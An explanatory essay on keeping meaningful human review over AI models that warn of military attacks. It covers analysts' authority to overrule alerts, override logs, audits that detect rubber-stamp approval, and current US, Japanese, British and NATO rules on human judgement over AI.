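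Careless review is older than AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident about an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. The false report about the Chinese ship fits that description.

A reviewer can also be blamed for an outcome they had little control over. Annett and Giordano argue that greater autonomy spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who caused an outcome. If software ranks the rail-yard picture nine-thousandth, the analyst on shift never sees it, but their name is still on the report saying they found nothing unusual. The people who chose the software, the ranking and the staffing are then better protected from blame than the analyst,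 who had no say in those choices.

These objections show that an agency can't prove it has oversight merely by having a person in place. They don't show that warning would improve without people, since a model alone can also rely on old data and can't call anyone to check.

### Rebuilding analysis around AI

Intelligence agencies traditionally collect information, process it, analyse it, write a report and send it out. Some practitioners think it is a mistake to add AI to these steps and have a person check each one. A proposal in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, would replace the sequence with a continuously updated record of judgements. The proposal's supporters build such programmes themselves, so they have a stake in its adoption.

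Under the proposal, when analysts judge how reliable a source is, how credible its information is and how much weight it deserves, they immediately record each judgement as structured data. Software reads incoming reports, matches them to the questions analysts have defined and updates the probabilities. Customers can query the latest judgement at any time. Once the outcome is known, the software scores the original judgements, which nobody may revise afterwards.

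This would help with the rail-yard informant. If his handler learned that he was lying, an analyst could lower his weighting once, and every estimate that relied on him would change. At present someone has to find and correct each report. One wrong weighting could also damage every estimate at once, although the record would make the error easier to trace.

The proposal's stated benefit is that an agency could measure how often its analysts are right and find out why they were wrong, with no promise that they will be right more often. The claim that this would be possible "for the first time in history" is overstated, because IARPA's forecasting competition already scored people's forecasts without any such redesign.

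For warning, the larger problem is that a commander who can query the system at any time may not be checking it when the estimate changes. If the probability at the rail yard jumps from 12 to 35 percent at three in the morning, he may well be asleep, and someone still needs the duty to wake him. A constantly changing estimate also makes it unclear which version a person approved, so the system would have to save a fixed copy whenever a warning goes out.

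Pentagon policy already favours redesign. In its January strategy, the Pentagon asks officials to imagine how they would have designed their procedures with today's AI, and then to rebuild them accordingly. A sensible agency would first run the old and new methods side by side on the same questions for a year.

### What an analyst needs to overrule a model

Standing orders should let the analyst on shift overrule the model without a superior's permission, either by dismissing an alert or by sending a warning when there has been no alert. For alerts about large attacks, a second analyst should have to agree to a dismissal, because a wrong dismissal could be disastrous. If a supervisor overrules the analyst, the commander should see both views. Superiors also have to accept that some reasonable dismissals will turn out to be wrong, or analysts will stop making them.

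The time available for a check depends on how early the alert comes and what has to happen afterwards:

$$t_{\text{check}} \le t_{\text{lead}} - t_{\text{delivery}} - t_{\text{response}}$$

Suppose an alert comes 40 minutes before a rocket attack. Passing on the message takes 5 minutes, and soldiers need 25 to reach shelter. That leaves 10 minutes for a check that normally takes 30. The software should therefore sound the alarm at once and let the analyst cancel it, because an unnecessary hour in a shelter does little harm, though the same arrangement would be reckless for a mobilisation.

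Access to sources means access to the original reports and images, including those the model did not use. According to ExecutiveBiz, Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence, a company that helps agencies adopt AI, points out that when an analyst pastes part of a report into an AI tool, the analyst knows what is missing but the next reviewer does not. Suitor wants the original question, the sources, the evidence for and against, the earlier judgements and the record of human review to be passed on with the work as a single file.

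A formal challenger's job is to argue against the current judgement. In 1976 the US government invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. The exercise influenced later estimates, but historians have since concluded that Team B exaggerated several Soviet programmes. A challenger can therefore make a judgement worse, so an agency should score challengers as it scores analysts. Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an office for assessment and challenge in 2022, partly to guard against the groupthink that an official inquiry had found in the case for invading Iraq. Leaders can ignore a challenger in a remote office, but a challenger inside the analysts' team may come to share their assumptions.

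The challenger could also be software. IARPA has a programme to develop AI that criticises analysts' draft reports and suggests evidence they overlooked. This is probably most useful when an analyst wrote the draft, because an estimate and a criticism produced by the same underlying model are likely to share blind spots.

A log of overrides should record the model's estimate, the analyst's decision, the reason and the outcome. The reason is the most useful of these. Suppose analysts in the 100-site system dismissed 200 alerts because they had information the model lacked, and attacks followed 2 of them. They dismissed another 200 because the alerts "seemed unlikely", and attacks followed 24. At the low threshold about 14 percent of alerts are real, so 200 dismissals at random would include about 28 real ones. Analysts with extra information were much better than chance at spotting false alerts,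 while those acting on a hunch were hardly better. Without the reasons, the agency would see only 26 wrong dismissals in 400 and might praise or restrict both groups alike.

Analysts need a fallback because a model can fail when a satellite feed stops, an enemy disrupts it, or a contract dispute arises. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 after it refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An agency should decide beforehand who may declare a model unfit and what analysts will do next. If each site takes half an hour, one analyst can check only 16 of the 100 sites in a shift, so the team needs to know which ones to check.

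Teams also have to practise this. The January strategy makes such practice harder to justify, because it orders a funding review of exercises and experiments that don't meaningfully incorporate AI. An agency could fairly reply that switching the model off tests how well people work with it.

### How an auditor would detect empty approval

An auditor can begin by comparing the time the checks require with the time analysts have. If a team receives six alerts a day and each check takes half an hour, it needs three analyst hours a day. If the roster provides one, most of the checks can't be happening, even if the forms record them as done.

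The auditor would next check the records for how long analysts spent on each alert, which sources they opened before deciding, and whether they pasted the same reason into dozens of forms. The auditor would also check approval rates. In the earlier example, the careful analyst approved about 30 percent of alerts and the compliant one about 83 percent. But a high rate proves nothing by itself, since an analyst working with a very precise model should approve most of its alerts. Analysts who know what the auditor counts can also inflate their recorded review time by leaving a document open without reading it.

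A test with planted cases is harder to fake. Suppose the auditor adds ten false alerts that a proper check would expose to each analyst's queue over several months. The careful analyst dismisses 80 percent of false alerts, and the compliant one dismisses 20 percent. If the auditor investigates anyone who dismisses fewer than five of the ten, the test will catch about 97 percent of compliant analysts and wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of careful ones. The auditor should also plant some real past alerts so that analysts can't pass by dismissing everything.

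Another test is to give all the analysts in an exercise the same evidence, but show half of them a model estimate of 12 percent and the other half an estimate of 2 percent. Some difference in their decisions is reasonable, because the estimate is information. If nearly everyone shown 12 percent approves the case and nearly everyone shown 2 percent dismisses it, the evidence had almost no effect on their decisions.

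An auditor who finds that analysts approved the model's predictions without properly checking them should ask why. Analysts who had the time and sources to check may need retraining. If they had neither, the fault lies with whoever wrote the roster or restricted their access.

### The rules in force

The best-known US rule on human judgement and AI, Directive 3000.09, is about weapons. The directive, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of War's summary. The Arms Control Association points out that it doesn't explain what "appropriate" means. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational use of AI-based systems, but that overstates its reach, because a model that only predicts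 attacks is not a weapon system.

That boundary could move. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted this, a warning model that fed targets into the chain might fall under the directive, but one that only alerted a garrison probably would not.

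The January 2026 strategy is mainly about adopting AI faster. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers." Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on the mission. A warning model would do well on usage even if analysts approved its output without reading it. The strategy includes two intelligence projects but doesn't require a person to review AI-assisted analysis.

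The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or alter a system the agencies depend on without government approval.

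The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability. The memorandum's accountability section covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations in these areas, but sets no rule about who answers for a mistaken warning or whether an analyst must check a model's output. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

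More detailed rules may follow. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Officials had the same period to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and standard testing methods were due 30 days later. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so analysts may be subject to rules that the public can't see.

The Pentagon has been much more specific about computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, a person must approve AI-generated changes to anything critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. A person may therefore have to approve an AI-generated change to the program that displays a warning, but none of the public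 texts discussed here requires a person to approve an AI-written warning itself.

| Rule | What it governs | What it requires of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Written analysis by US intelligence agencies | Describe the quality of sources and methods; no mention of AI |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon systems | Use appropriate judgement over the use of force |
| January 2026 strategy | AI adoption in the Pentagon | No rule on reviewing analysis |
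| June 2026 memorandum | AI in defence and intelligence agencies | Keep systems controllable and protect civil liberties; no rule on reviewing analysis |
| September 2026 instruction | Pentagon software | Approve AI-generated changes to critical functions |

Officials don't always follow written principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on the six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon issued in 2021, which include real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled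 three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the tenets are in a memo, which the director of the review noted is not a department instruction.

Japan's Ministry of Defense set out a broader principle in July 2024, in its first basic policy on AI. The policy warns of errors and bias, calls for a human-centred approach and treats AI as an aid to human judgement, so people have to stay involved. It expressly covers AI that helps commanders make decisions, so it is closer to warning work than a directive on weapons is. It says little about political leaders deciding whether to go to war. The principle also leaves open how long a duty officer may take to check an alert and what happens if the officer disagrees with it.

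Britain and NATO use similarly general language. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Like the American wording, these phrases leave each organisation to decide what is appropriate.

An agency could settle that question for its own analysts by issuing standing orders that give them the time, the sources and the right to dismiss an alert. In the Pentagon, however, such an order would be a non-statutory requirement, and the January strategy, as worded, would let the Barrier Removal Board waive it.
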